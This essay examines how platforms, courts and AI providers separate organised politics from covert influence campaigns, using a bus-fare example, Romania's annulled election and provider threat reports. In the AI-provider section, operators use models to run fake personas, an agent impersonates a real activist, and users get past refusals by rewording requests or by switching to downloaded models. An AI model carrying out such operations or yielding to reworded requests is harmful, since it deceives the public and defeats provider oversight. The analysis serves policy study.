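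That is a real safeguard, but it has two weaknesses. A large movement will accumulate more violations than a small one because it has more members, and Gleicher did not say how many violations, or what share of members committing them, would make a network harmful. The safeguard also depends on content rules that can change. Health misinformation was among the charges against the Querdenken network, and in 2023 Meta withdrew its COVID-19 misinformation rules in countries that had ended their health emergencies, including the United States.

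The intent test that Starbird and colleagues suggested lacks that safeguard because it can reach posts that break no rule. That would make it more useful against campaigns of legitimate speech, but also more dangerous to protesters. If the residents in version A had adopted an argument that an operator first circulated, a platform applying the test could hide their posts along with the operator's.

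### A hidden foreign state

People who draw the line at the sponsor start by asking who is entitled to take part in a country's politics. On this view, residents may argue about their bus fare however they like, but a foreign government should not secretly join in, because voters who don't know it is speaking can't take its motives into account.

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, defines foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behavior that threatens, or could harm, values, procedures and political processes. The activity must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. It may be carried out by states or non-state actors, including their proxies inside and outside their own territory. An operation made up of lawful posts can therefore qualify. The definition doesn't specify how much foreign involvement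 makes an operation foreign, which is a problem when a local company sells the same services to everyone.

US law relies on disclosure. Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act in 1938, largely in response to Nazi propaganda. With some exemptions, the Act covers people who do political or publicity work in the United States at the direction or request of a foreign government, party, company or individual. They must register with the Justice Department, report their activities and payments, and label the material they distribute, but the Act does not restrict what they say.

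The closest real parallel to version C is a case brought under this law. In September 2024 the department charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with conspiring to violate the act by secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by well-known American commentators. Several said they hadn't known where the money came from. The commentators appeared under their own names, so a rule against false identity would not have covered them. In February 2025, however, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to reserve criminal charges under the act for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

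In the bus-fare example, the sponsor test does not restrict the residents or the union. Whether it restricts the paid posters and the sockpuppets depends on who is behind them. If a foreign ministry hired the public relations firm, the campaign is an offence even though each poster is real. If a rival transport company in the same city hired it, or if the mayor's own party ran the sockpuppets, nobody has broken a rule about foreign interference.

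That gap is serious because governments also deceive their own citizens, and they can do it without a foreign state. *Beyond detection* (2026), a study of Serbia's ruling party, describes party-aligned networks that imitate grassroots support and blend into ordinary political discussion. It draws on published reports, mostly not in English, rather than new account data, so it is better evidence of the method than of its scale.

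One remedy is to require disclosure from every sponsor. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required political advertisements, including those meant to influence local regulation, to name who paid for them. It also bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. In an EU city, version C would probably count as unlabelled political advertising no matter who the client was.

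### The right to hear foreign speech

The main argument against a test based on foreignness is that it can burden the audience's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court considered a law that made the Post Office hold certain mail from abroad if officials judged it to be communist political propaganda, and deliver it only if the addressee returned a card requesting it. Corliss Lamont, a publisher of pamphlets, sued after the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. The Court struck the law down because it burdened Lamont's own First Amendment rights, so it did not need to decide whether the Chinese government had any.

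evelyn douek applied this concern to social media in *The Free Speech Blind Spot* (2021). She argued that the debate about election interference had treated foreignness as reason enough to suppress speech, with too little attention to what listeners lose. Foreigners often have something worthwhile to say about another country's politics, and a climate treaty or a war affects people who can't vote on it. Open state media raise a similar problem. A Lawfare analysis of Meta's options accepted that they can do significant harm, but warned that restrictions can cut people off from news about local events that affect their daily lives.

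*Lamont* protects a hidden sponsor less than an open one. Lamont knew that the *Peking Review* came from Beijing, whereas people who read posts by 200 invented residents don't know that the posts come from a ministry. The Court was more lenient toward disclosure requirements in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). A California state senator wanted to show three Canadian films that the registration act classed as "political propaganda", and the Court upheld the label because Congress had left people free to see the films.

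Together, the two cases support telling readers who the sponsor is rather than removing the material. Neither binds a private platform, and labels are little use against an operator who doesn't disclose the sponsor. But once a platform discovers such an operation, it could in principle identify the sponsor and leave the posts up. Platforms usually remove the posts instead, so readers can't reconsider the argument knowing who made it.

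US courts have accepted stricter limits for elections themselves. In *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban on most foreign nationals' campaign contributions and spending for or against candidates, and the Supreme Court affirmed the result. But the lower court read the ban as leaving foreigners free to spend money arguing about issues. Under that reading, a foreign-funded advertisement about bus fares would be allowed as long as it didn't ask anyone to vote for or against a councillor.

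### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right, pro-Russian independent, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. He had declared no campaign spending. The president then released intelligence files in which officials alleged an "aggressive promotion campaign" on TikTok, including payments of $381,000 to influencers, according to ABC News' *EU investigates TikTok over Romanian presidential election safeguards*. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Romanian intelligence called the campaign "highly organized" and said its accounts had posted identical messages.

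On 6 December the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the first round. OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania’s Cancelled Presidential Elections* put the undeclared promotion at over €1 million.

The files contained strong suggestions of Russian involvement. Officials compared one campaign, in which influencers described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, to one Russia had run in Ukraine. Two weeks after the annulment, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which belonged to the governing coalition and had its own candidate in the race. The party said it had commissioned a general campaign to encourage voting and had not meant to help Georgescu.

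This finding concerned only part of the promotion and did not rule out Russian involvement in the rest. Romanian prosecutors said in September 2025 that Russia had waged a hybrid campaign against the election. The influencers' videos did not change after Snoop's report, but a foreign-sponsor test would have reclassified them from evidence of interference by a hostile state to a domestic party's badly controlled advertising. If everyone had to disclose, the offence would be the same whoever the sponsor was.

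Uncertain attribution matters more when an election depends on it. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should not annul elections based solely on classified intelligence. More than two million people had voted for Georgescu, and nobody has shown how many of them the videos persuaded.

TikTok told the EU that it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanian audiences in 2024, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). According to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), TikTok also reported that in December 2024 a network of 27,217 accounts, working through a seller of fake engagement, had tried to promote Georgescu and the nationalist party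 AUR with mass comments. TikTok could act against such accounts under its ordinary rules without knowing who the seller's customer was.

The European Commission opened a formal case against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission is asking whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks to the election, so it can reach a finding without settling whether Russia or a Romanian party paid for any particular video. TikTok could be fined up to 6 percent of its global turnover. It has denied falling short. It said it doesn't accept paid political advertising and that it acted within 24 hours on videos Romanian officials had reported for lacking the required identifiers.

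Romanian officials share responsibility for the late response. According to Lupu's *Eșecul prevenției online în 2024* (2026), they asked the Commission for help with social media only after the first round. In an open letter quoted in the DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024), 21 Romanian civil society organisations criticised TikTok, the Commission and the national regulator, and condemned the authorities' haphazard attempts to restrict online speech.

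In September 2026 the European Parliament voted 420 to 220 for recommendations that cited the Romanian case as a reason to strengthen defences against foreign interference, according to Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania”* (2026). The Commission's case against TikTok was still open in October 2026, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said other European elections could supply further evidence. Romania had held its new vote in May 2025, after the electoral authorities barred Georgescu from standing.

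## Where AI model providers draw the line

Romanian investigators had to trace finished videos back to whoever ordered them. A model provider may see the order itself, along with any instruction to hide the connection between the posts.

### What a provider can see

Some operators reveal their plans to the AI provider as well as their drafts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A ChatGPT user in Pakistan pasted in the instructions they had received for running the campaign and asked for help carrying them out. Each fake account was to post 20 times a day, and the organisers wanted daily progress updates. OpenAI could therefore read the plan itself, whereas posting times and network addresses can only suggest that accounts are following one.

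Providers may also learn a user's intent, which platforms usually have to infer. According to Anthropic, someone running a network that published invented news in Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

Anthropic relies on public sources, press reports and data from other companies to find out what happens to text after it leaves its service. A provider may also see only a small part of the work that goes into a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users in Russia who generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. OpenAI's models had produced none of the articles on the institute's website, and 34 of the 36 that investigators checked were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. OpenAI couldn't determine how the Russian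 users were connected to a few real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute. Based only on their ChatGPT requests, the users could have been doing publicity for a think tank.

The same announcement defines covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who don't reveal their true identity or intentions. Anthropic's broader definition covers efforts to manipulate public discussion with the intent to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence" what people believe or do, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination". Because of the word "typically", an operation that hides nothing could still qualify if it sets out to distort. Google's policy for its AI products doesn't define the term.

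Investigators use these definitions to decide what to look for. The companies' usage policies, which tell customers what they may do, differ much more.

### OpenAI's limit on scale

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit deceit, spam and impersonation, so an operator who invents 200 people breaks them. They also prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting), and the ban on campaigning applies even to people who deceive nobody.

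OpenAI explains this ban in a help article, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*. Campaigning means generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that argues, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. The restrictions apply to every user, including people with no connection to an official campaign. OpenAI prohibits individualised or segmented messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent".

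A campaign also can't use OpenAI's tools to decide which voter should get which message, to feed messages into another company's distribution software, or to run a public chatbot for voters or journalists. OpenAI lists campaign emails and push notifications alongside fake endorsements, fake voter letters and other astroturfing as examples of violations. An honest newsletter and a forged voter letter are therefore both violations, although the forged letter would also break the rule against deceit.

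Campaign staff may use OpenAI's tools to write internal memos, summarise polling, analyse budgets, improve accessibility and plan events. They may also get help with slogans, speeches and talking points that a person will deliver. A candidate can therefore get help with a speech to ten thousand people, but not with a campaign email to the same audience. OpenAI gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled".

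OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeated the ban in October, before the US midterm elections, and specified that it covers images and video. OpenAI also refuses political advertising on its own platform. It presents the ban as a measure for a period in which norms are still developing, but it was already cautious about mass-produced posts in February 2021, when its rules excluded tweet generators.

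OpenAI's staff can often apply this rule by reading the conversation, a practical advantage the company doesn't mention. A request for 500 tailored emails supporting a candidate breaks the rule regardless of who sends them or what name they sign. The rule also restricts honest campaigns, and it probably hinders a first-time candidate with no staff more than an incumbent who already employs writers.

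### Anthropic's change of rule

Anthropic's rule used to be stricter than OpenAI's current one. An earlier version forbade users to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Read literally, this would have barred a resident from asking Claude, Anthropic's model, for help with a single post about the bus fare.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained why the company dropped its broad ban on lobbying and campaign content. Anthropic had adopted the ban because the effect of AI-generated content on democratic processes was unknown, and it still took that risk seriously. But users had complained that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, Anthropic prohibited only political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or involved voter and campaign targeting.

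Anthropic has since dropped its ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting", according to Rijo (2026), who compared the old policy with the one that took effect on 12 November 2026 in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Anthropic still forbids compiling people's data into profiles for sale or disclosure without their consent, but only when this serves another prohibited use. A party could now apparently use Claude to write a different letter to every voter on its list, as long as the letters were truthful and didn't hide that a machine had written them. OpenAI forbids personalizing campaign letters in this way.

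The new policy also brings together rules that were previously spread across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, as Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains. They now apply equally to political and commercial campaigns. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, nobody may use its products to:

- create fake people, accounts, news outlets or organisations, or impersonate real ones, to mislead others about the origin of a message, "how widely a view is held", or whether they are talking to a human
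- misrepresent or intentionally conceal who is sponsoring content meant to influence the public or officials
- spread content through apparently independent outlets or accounts to hide its common source
- plant content with a false origin where search engines and AI systems will find it
- build, sell or raise money for tools that do these things

The first item covers deception about popularity, which Meta has removed from its main rule. The second also covers real people who hide that a client is paying them.

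A separate section on democratic processes prohibits mass automated messages to voters or officials that conceal their artificial origin, invented statements attributed to candidates, false information about voting, and deception or intimidation meant to keep people from taking part. It allows openly asking for votes.

This policy is fairer to honest campaigners than a limit on scale, but harder for Anthropic to apply, because whether a post conceals its sponsor depends on how somebody publishes it. As Rijo points out, the previous text let Anthropic restrict a user if it learned of a violation, while the new one requires only suspicion. The possible penalties now also include warnings and limits. When Anthropic can see only the drafting, it may have nothing more than suspicion to act on, but acting on suspicion makes users depend more on its guess about what they intend.

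*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found violations of its election rules in about 0.002 percent of them, or one in 50,000. This rate doesn't measure how much material those conversations produced, even though a single conversation can yield hundreds of posts.

### Agents that run the accounts

Operators can also use a model to run the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operator who managed more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients. Claude wrote comments for each persona and decided whether the persona should like, share, answer or ignore a real user's post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. They promoted moderate political views over a long period and never went viral, so content rules would probably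 have caught little of this activity.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies the company's rules to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through websites and other software. It prohibits using agents to automate influence operations, run multiple accounts to evade detection, produce artificial likes and comments, manipulate online polls, or report people in bulk. The ban on bulk reporting applies whether or not the accounts used are fake, unlike the mass-reporting clause in Meta's rule on inauthentic behavior.

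Under Anthropic's current policy, users are responsible for what their agents do, and any chatbot or agent that deals directly with the public must disclose that it is AI. A candidate could therefore use Claude to answer voters' questions through a chatbot that identifies itself as AI. OpenAI's policy would prohibit this even if the chatbot identified itself in every message.

### Exceptions for government customers

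Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its restrictions to their public mission and legal authorities, if it judges the contract's limits and the available safeguards adequate. The clause doesn't list which restrictions Anthropic may relax, and it doesn't exclude the ban on deceptive campaigns. The wording therefore doesn't rule out a contract allowing covert messaging abroad, though it isn't evidence that such a contract exists.

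OpenAI can likewise exempt specific partners from some of its restrictions, case by case. It gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement customers as an example, and they must still follow separate principles on issues such as mass surveillance and human judgment. It doesn't say whether an exemption could cover political messaging.

Anyone who thinks secret government campaigns are especially harmful, as Gleicher did in 2019, has reason to want a clearer limit here than either company provides.

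### Google's shorter rule

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not ban campaigning. When the purpose is to deceive, it forbids misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes, undisclosed impersonation, and false claims that a human alone created the content. It also prohibits "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions". Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm.

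This Google policy doesn't prohibit a party from generating 10,000 honest emails. It also doesn't mention fake accounts, coordination or hidden sponsors, so a reviewer would have to treat a network of sockpuppets as one of the "other deceptive actions". This gives Google room to act, but a public relations firm can learn very little from the policy in advance about where the limit is.

### Fifty tweets about an electricity tariff

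Anthropic banned a user in Kenya for work that closely resembles the bus-fare campaign. In several sessions, the user had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets and explicitly told it to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comments, not a coordinated campaign. Many of the tweets praised Opiyo Wandayi, the energy minister, for stopping a planned increase in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart ahead of the 2027 election.

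According to Anthropic, the user had decided on the political message before turning to Claude. They supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and often the drafts. Claude made the wording sound more human, counted the characters, and in some sessions packaged all 50 posts so the user could copy them at once.

Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, though it considered the campaign plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition. The same user had also used the template, word for word, to advertise Kenyan shops, with a link in every fifth post. This suggests the user was a small marketing business that had taken on political work. Anthropic says agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to shape opinion.

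Anthropic's report doesn't identify which clause the user broke. The case appears to be based on the instruction to disguise a planned campaign and on the clusters of inauthentic accounts that investigators found promoting posts about Wandayi on X. Neither the subject nor the quantity can have been the violation, since thanking a minister for lower bills is ordinary politics and Anthropic sets no limit on quantity.

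The instruction and the accounts both matter as evidence. The instruction alone would be weak, because people often ask copywriters to make advertising sound natural, and many ask chatbots to sound less like chatbots. Judged without the instruction, the accounts might have been reposting text that a party had circulated openly.

Anthropic says the campaign stayed within a group of fake accounts and local influencers, but it doesn't say how many there were of each. If most of the posters were invented, this was version D of the bus-fare campaign. If most were real influencers who were paid, it was closer to version C, and the deception was about the payment. Anthropic says its policy already prohibited networks of fake accounts, and the new clause on concealed sponsorship also expressly covers hidden clients.

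A union officer could make nearly the same request, asking for 50 posts about the tariff, each in a different voice, for members to adapt. Anthropic's rules allow this if the members post as themselves and the union is open about its role. If she asked Claude to make the posts look spontaneous, it would be less clear whether the rules allowed it. The members would actually hold the view, so the posts wouldn't mislead anyone about how many people held it. She would break the rule on hidden sponsorship only if a union that pays nobody to post counts as a sponsor, which the policy doesn't specify. Anthropic can act on suspicion, so she could lose her account before anyone answered that question.

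The minister's press office could have Claude write 50 posts for the ministry's own accounts, but it would break the rules if it gave those posts to party loyalists to publish as their own spontaneous opinions. An advertising agency could have Claude write 50 captions for a shop's account, but not 50 comments from imaginary customers, because the rules now cover fake reviews and commercial astroturfing in the same section as political deception.

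OpenAI's rule would produce different results. A party press officer who openly asked for 50 posts supporting a candidate would break it. The tweets about Wandayi are harder to classify, because a minister who stops a price increase isn't necessarily a candidate, although OpenAI does count implied advocacy. The tweets about the opposition fit the definition better. Anthropic began its investigation after OpenAI passed on a tip about related "recidivist activity", meaning that someone had apparently returned to ChatGPT after earlier enforcement.

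### State broadcasters and an exile movement

The Kenyan posts would have been unremarkable if 50 real supporters had written them. Anthropic had more to object to in two other cases from the same report.

The first concerned four accounts whose users prepared material for Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, had Claude turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Several outlets then ran versions of the same story and so seemed to confirm one another. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. A contractor for Sputnik's Spanish-language service supplied material to a Telegram channel that presented itself as independent. In both cases, readers were misled about where the material came from.

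Another user, an employee of a Russian state-owned outlet, prepared captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts. Viewers of a state broadcaster can know who is speaking, and Anthropic describes no disguised outlet in this part of the case. Anthropic says the users had tried to conceal their identities, but hiding them from a provider does not in itself deceive an audience. The user's employer seems to have counted for more than any deception of viewers. Anthropic would presumably have treated the same captions as normal newsroom work if a Danish public broadcaster had asked for them.

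The second case involved the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, or MEK, an opposition movement in exile. Anthropic linked the activity to the movement and its political front, and found that at least four of the people involved worked for the front's official media. They shared an AI agent whose memory files listed approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection. On their instructions, the agent imitated a real activist, using about 8,400 Telegram posts as a guide to his style, and held live conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realize they weren't talking to him. The users also profiled people inside Iran by city, occupation, political alignment and arrest history.

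The MEK has a better reason for secrecy than a state broadcaster, since its supporters in Iran risk arrest. But impersonating an activist to people who trust him doesn't protect those supporters, and a file of arrest histories could endanger them if it leaked. The movement's Instagram posts are a closer call. Initial posts deliberately left out its name to look like unaffiliated news, and elsewhere it used AI-generated avatars made to look like average Iranians to promote its president's programme. Anthropic's ban on fake personas makes no exception for political exiles. Its stated exceptions, in the section on disinformation, are for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction.

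This strictness makes the rule easier to apply evenly. Anthropic acted against an apparent supporter of Kenya's government, opponents of Iran's, and a French advertising agency whose fake news sites took different sides for different clients. A rule based on foreign sponsorship would also have required Anthropic to decide whether exiles addressing their own country count as foreign.

### What a refusal achieves

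In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. The plan included negative comments, posts about the cost of living, and complaints to politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help.

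At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. According to OpenAI, the report broadly followed the rejected plan and indicated that the campaign had gone ahead. Investigators found one of the campaign's hashtags on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, along with memes that OpenAI's models did not appear to have produced.

The refusal evidently didn't stop this user, who had other resources. According to one of the user's reports, 300 people in a single province worked on such operations. Another described experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run on their own machines, where no provider can refuse a request or close an account. The platforms seem to have hindered the campaign more. By the user's assessment, they removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days.

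OpenAI learned a great deal about the operation because the user came back. The user's status reports described harassment of Chinese dissidents abroad, fake accounts on many platforms, and false complaints meant to get critics suspended. OpenAI matched some of these claims to public posts before describing them in its own report. ChatGPT had refused to help plan one campaign, but it had edited the status reports on others.

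A refusal can change what an operator produces. In the Central African Republic, a user working for a Russian operation asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user used claims from anonymous sources instead. The campaign continued, but the refusal may have spared the people the user wanted to name. Refusals achieved less in Malaysia, where a company was building a system to run about 1,000 fake accounts. Anthropic reports that when Claude refused a request, the user negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same result.

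Small operators can switch tools too. A user in Russia who wrote articles for African news sites asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Gemini, Google's model. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Tips between companies, like the one that led Anthropic to the Kenyan user, make it harder to switch among providers that cooperate. They don't stop operators from switching to downloaded models.

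These examples probably make refusals look less effective than they are. Companies write reports about people who persisted, and someone who gave up after the first refusal leaves little to investigate. The number of campaigns that end this way is unknown.

### The bus-fare campaign with an AI model

If the people in each version of the bus-fare campaign used an AI model to write the posts, the three companies' rules would apply roughly as follows.

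| Version | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: each resident asks for help with one post | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| B: a union officer asks for 200 posts for members to use | Unclear; could count as lobbying | Allowed if the union's part is open | Allowed |
| C: a firm writes posts for 200 people and hides the payment | Probably forbidden as deceit, astroturfing or lobbying | Forbidden because the sponsor is hidden | Unclear; depends on what counts as a deceptive action |
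| D: one operator writes for 200 invented people | Forbidden as deceit | Forbidden as the use of fake personas | Forbidden if the reviewer treats it as a deceptive action |

Whether OpenAI's rules allow the union's 200 posts depends on how the city decides on the fare increase. If the council decides, the posts aren't campaigning under OpenAI's definition, because the increase isn't a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. They might still count as lobbying, which OpenAI also prohibits but doesn't define in its article on campaigning. If the city held a referendum on the increase, the posts would be prohibited campaign messaging, even if every one named the union.

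Meta's current rule on inauthentic behavior doesn't cover the paid posters, but they break Anthropic's rule and probably OpenAI's. Those two rules are hard to enforce against the firm, because a request for 200 posts needn't mention the payment. The union officer, the firm and the operator could all start with the same request. Anthropic could identify the Kenyan campaign because the user described the deception explicitly and another company sent a tip. An operator who asks for ten posts at a time and explains nothing will look much like the union officer, and one who uses a downloaded model won't appear in any provider's records.

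## The case for a narrow line

An honest union officer and a dishonest public relations firm can ask an AI model for the same thing, because organised politics largely consists of getting many people to deliver a message that a few people wrote. Petition organisers write one text for thousands to sign. Phone-bank callers read from a script, and some are paid. Pamphleteers have written under false names for centuries. Investigators treat shared wording, central direction, payment and hidden authors as warning signs, yet all four are common in lawful politics.

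People who put civil liberties first therefore want platforms to remove accounts only for the clearest deception, such as using fake personas. In doubtful cases, they want platforms to do nothing or take a milder step than removal.

### Where coordination begins

Suppose two neighbours agree to complain about the bus fare on the same evening. People in a residents' group chat then suggest wording, a union circulates a script, and finally a firm offers people money to complain. Each step adds a little organisation, and none of them marks the point where ordinary politics ends.

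evelyn douek built her argument on this difficulty in Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020). She asked how many accounts make a network, and whether hiding a location or a financial tie is enough to make an account fake. Hardly anything online is wholly authentic, she observed, since most of it tries in some way to game the ranking algorithms. Michael Bloomberg's 2020 presidential campaign left platforms scrambling, because its employees tweeted identical messages and it paid influencers to post memes. Choosing a cut-off is therefore "far from a value-free judgment call". Whoever chooses it decides which kinds of politics to tolerate.

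Shannon McGregor has observed that campaigns routinely enlist supporters to post. If nearly every serious campaign coordinates, a rule against coordination would leave platforms to choose which ones to punish.

A matter of degree can still have a sensible cut-off. People mature gradually, but a voting age of eighteen works because a legislature set it publicly and anyone can check a date of birth. douek objected mainly to companies setting their limits with little explanation or oversight. She wanted them to keep trying, and called for open debate, fuller definitions and changes to algorithmic amplification.

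Her argument does favour a cut-off that requires little judgment from the company. It may be hard to find out whether 200 people exist, but the answer doesn't depend on the reviewer's politics, as it does when the reviewer has to decide whether a union is too well organised.

### Turning Point Action's paid teenagers

In the summer of 2020 Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the American conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, paid young people in Arizona, some of them minors, to post in support of Donald Trump. According to the Daily Herald's *Pro-Trump group pays teens to post online*, a reprint of the Washington Post's investigation, they took lines from a shared document, changed the beginning and end of each, and limited how often they posted it to avoid automated detection. Several used their real names or variations of them, while others apparently used pseudonyms or ran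 more than one account. They didn't disclose the payments.

Researchers at Indiana University searched for the network on Twitter by starting with a few known accounts and adding any that had posted the same text as at least two others. They found 35 accounts and 4,401 tweets with identical content, and 95 percent of the tweets were replies to media organisations (Observatory on Social Media, *Evidence of a coordinated network amplifying inauthentic narratives*). The same search would have picked up the union members who pasted their union's text about the bus fare.

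Turning Point Action's field director called the work "sincere political activism conducted by real people". Jake Hoffman, who ran Rally Forge, the marketing firm that managed it, compared the shared document to those that phone banks use. The comparison is fair for the script, but phone-bank callers generally say which campaign they are calling for. Facebook later described the teenagers as posing as unaffiliated voters, in a report quoted by Columbia Journalism Review.

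The platforms gave different grounds for acting:

- In September, Twitter suspended at least 20 accounts for "platform manipulation and spam". Its rules barred paying others for artificial amplification even if each person used only one account.
- At the same time, Facebook removed accounts for breaking its limits on having several, according to KVIA's *Twitter and Facebook shut down accounts*.
- In October, Facebook removed 202 accounts, 54 Pages and 76 Instagram accounts as CIB and banned Rally Forge. Gleicher (2020), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, gave the use of fictitious accounts and personas as the basis.
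- Twitter suspended another 262 accounts the same day, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2020). Neither company penalised Turning Point USA, and Facebook said it couldn't determine how much the group's leaders had known.

Twitter's grounds for removal were broad enough to cover a teenager who posted sincerely from a single account. Facebook's stated grounds were narrower, but its takedown also affected real people. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reply-Guys Go Hunting* (2020) examined 196 of the removed profiles. About a dozen were demonstrably authentic, including those of executives. The rest were either fakes or accounts that seemed to belong to real paid commenters, several under the names of Arizona students. Facebook also removed the Pages of two photography businesses and a clothing company, apparently because their owner was closely involved in Rally Forge.

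According to the Stanford researchers, most of the material was ordinary advocacy. The fake accounts were much harder to defend. In mid-2019, a Twitter persona that had promoted democratic socialism and opposed gun rights began recommending trophy hunting, which Rally Forge was promoting for another client. Pseudonyms protect people who hold an opinion, but that defense doesn't apply to a persona whose opinions changed with the firm's contracts.

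A narrow rule would have removed the personas and duplicate accounts and left each student one account. The Stanford researchers would have gone further, because they thought platforms could properly enforce rules against "secret coordination or unearned amplification" if they did so transparently. Civil libertarians have good reason to resist "unearned", because a reviewer would have to decide how much attention a cause deserves. Their case is weaker on secrecy, because under the narrow rule the students' readers still would not have known about the money.

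### The empty seats in Tulsa

On 11 June 2020, Mary Jo Laupp, a 51-year-old grandmother in Iowa, posted a TikTok video urging people to reserve free tickets for Trump's rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and leave the seats empty. Teenagers and K-pop fans spread the idea. Trump's campaign manager, Brad Parscale, announced more than a million ticket requests, but the fire marshal counted just under 6,200 people in the 19,000-seat arena, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How teens used TikTok to troll Donald Trump's Tulsa rally* (2020).

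The Monitor's report judged it unlikely that the sign-ups caused the low turnout, though they may have inflated expectations. In *Trump Campaign Statement on Bogus Claims of Ticket Hacking*, Parscale (2020) denied even that, saying the campaign had weeded out tens of thousands of bogus phone numbers and that nobody needed a reservation to get in.

The prank was coordinated and deceptive, and its participants tried to hide it. Many deleted their videos within 48 hours and traded advice on getting temporary phone numbers. douek enjoyed the story but asked whether people would have laughed if QAnon conspiracy theorists had done the same to a Joe Biden rally. Facebook told her that the prank wasn't coordinated inauthentic behavior, because it involved no fake accounts and misled people off the platform, not Facebook's users.

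That answer is the same for the QAnon version, and this consistency is the main attraction of a narrow line. It would also be the same for Russian teenagers, unless the platform had a separate rule for foreign speakers.

### What American law protects

The US Supreme Court has repeatedly protected organised and anonymous political activity from the government. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state had demanded the names and addresses of all the civil rights organisation's members in Alabama. The NAACP showed that members whose names had become public had been fired and threatened with violence. The Court held that forcing the NAACP to hand over the list would violate its members' freedom to associate.

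In *Talley v. California* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required leaflets to carry the names and addresses of the people behind them. The city had fined a man for handing out unsigned leaflets that called for a boycott over racial discrimination in hiring. The Court noted that persecuted groups had often relied on anonymity.

Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for distributing anonymous leaflets against a school tax. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the state could punish fraud directly but couldn't ban anonymous campaign literature in general.

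These decisions protect a hidden sponsor less than they may appear to. The NAACP campaigned openly in its own name and withheld its members' names, whereas Turning Point Action stayed out of sight while some of the teenagers it paid posted under their own names. Hoffman defended this by pointing to the risk of online bullying and physical harm. A disclosure naming only the payer would reveal much less about a teenager than Alabama sought about NAACP members, though it might still attract abuse. The Court has also accepted disclosure of funders more readily than disclosure of authors. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld requirements that certain election advertisements name who paid for them.

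All these cases limit the government, so a teenager whose account Twitter suspends can't rely on them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts, and sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined the laws' full range of applications. But the majority explained that a platform makes protected expressive choices when it applies its own standards to a feed, and that a state may not override those choices to improve the balance of views. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) also bars officials from coercing private companies into suppressing speech for them, so the city council couldn't lawfully threaten a platform until it deleted the posts about bus fares.

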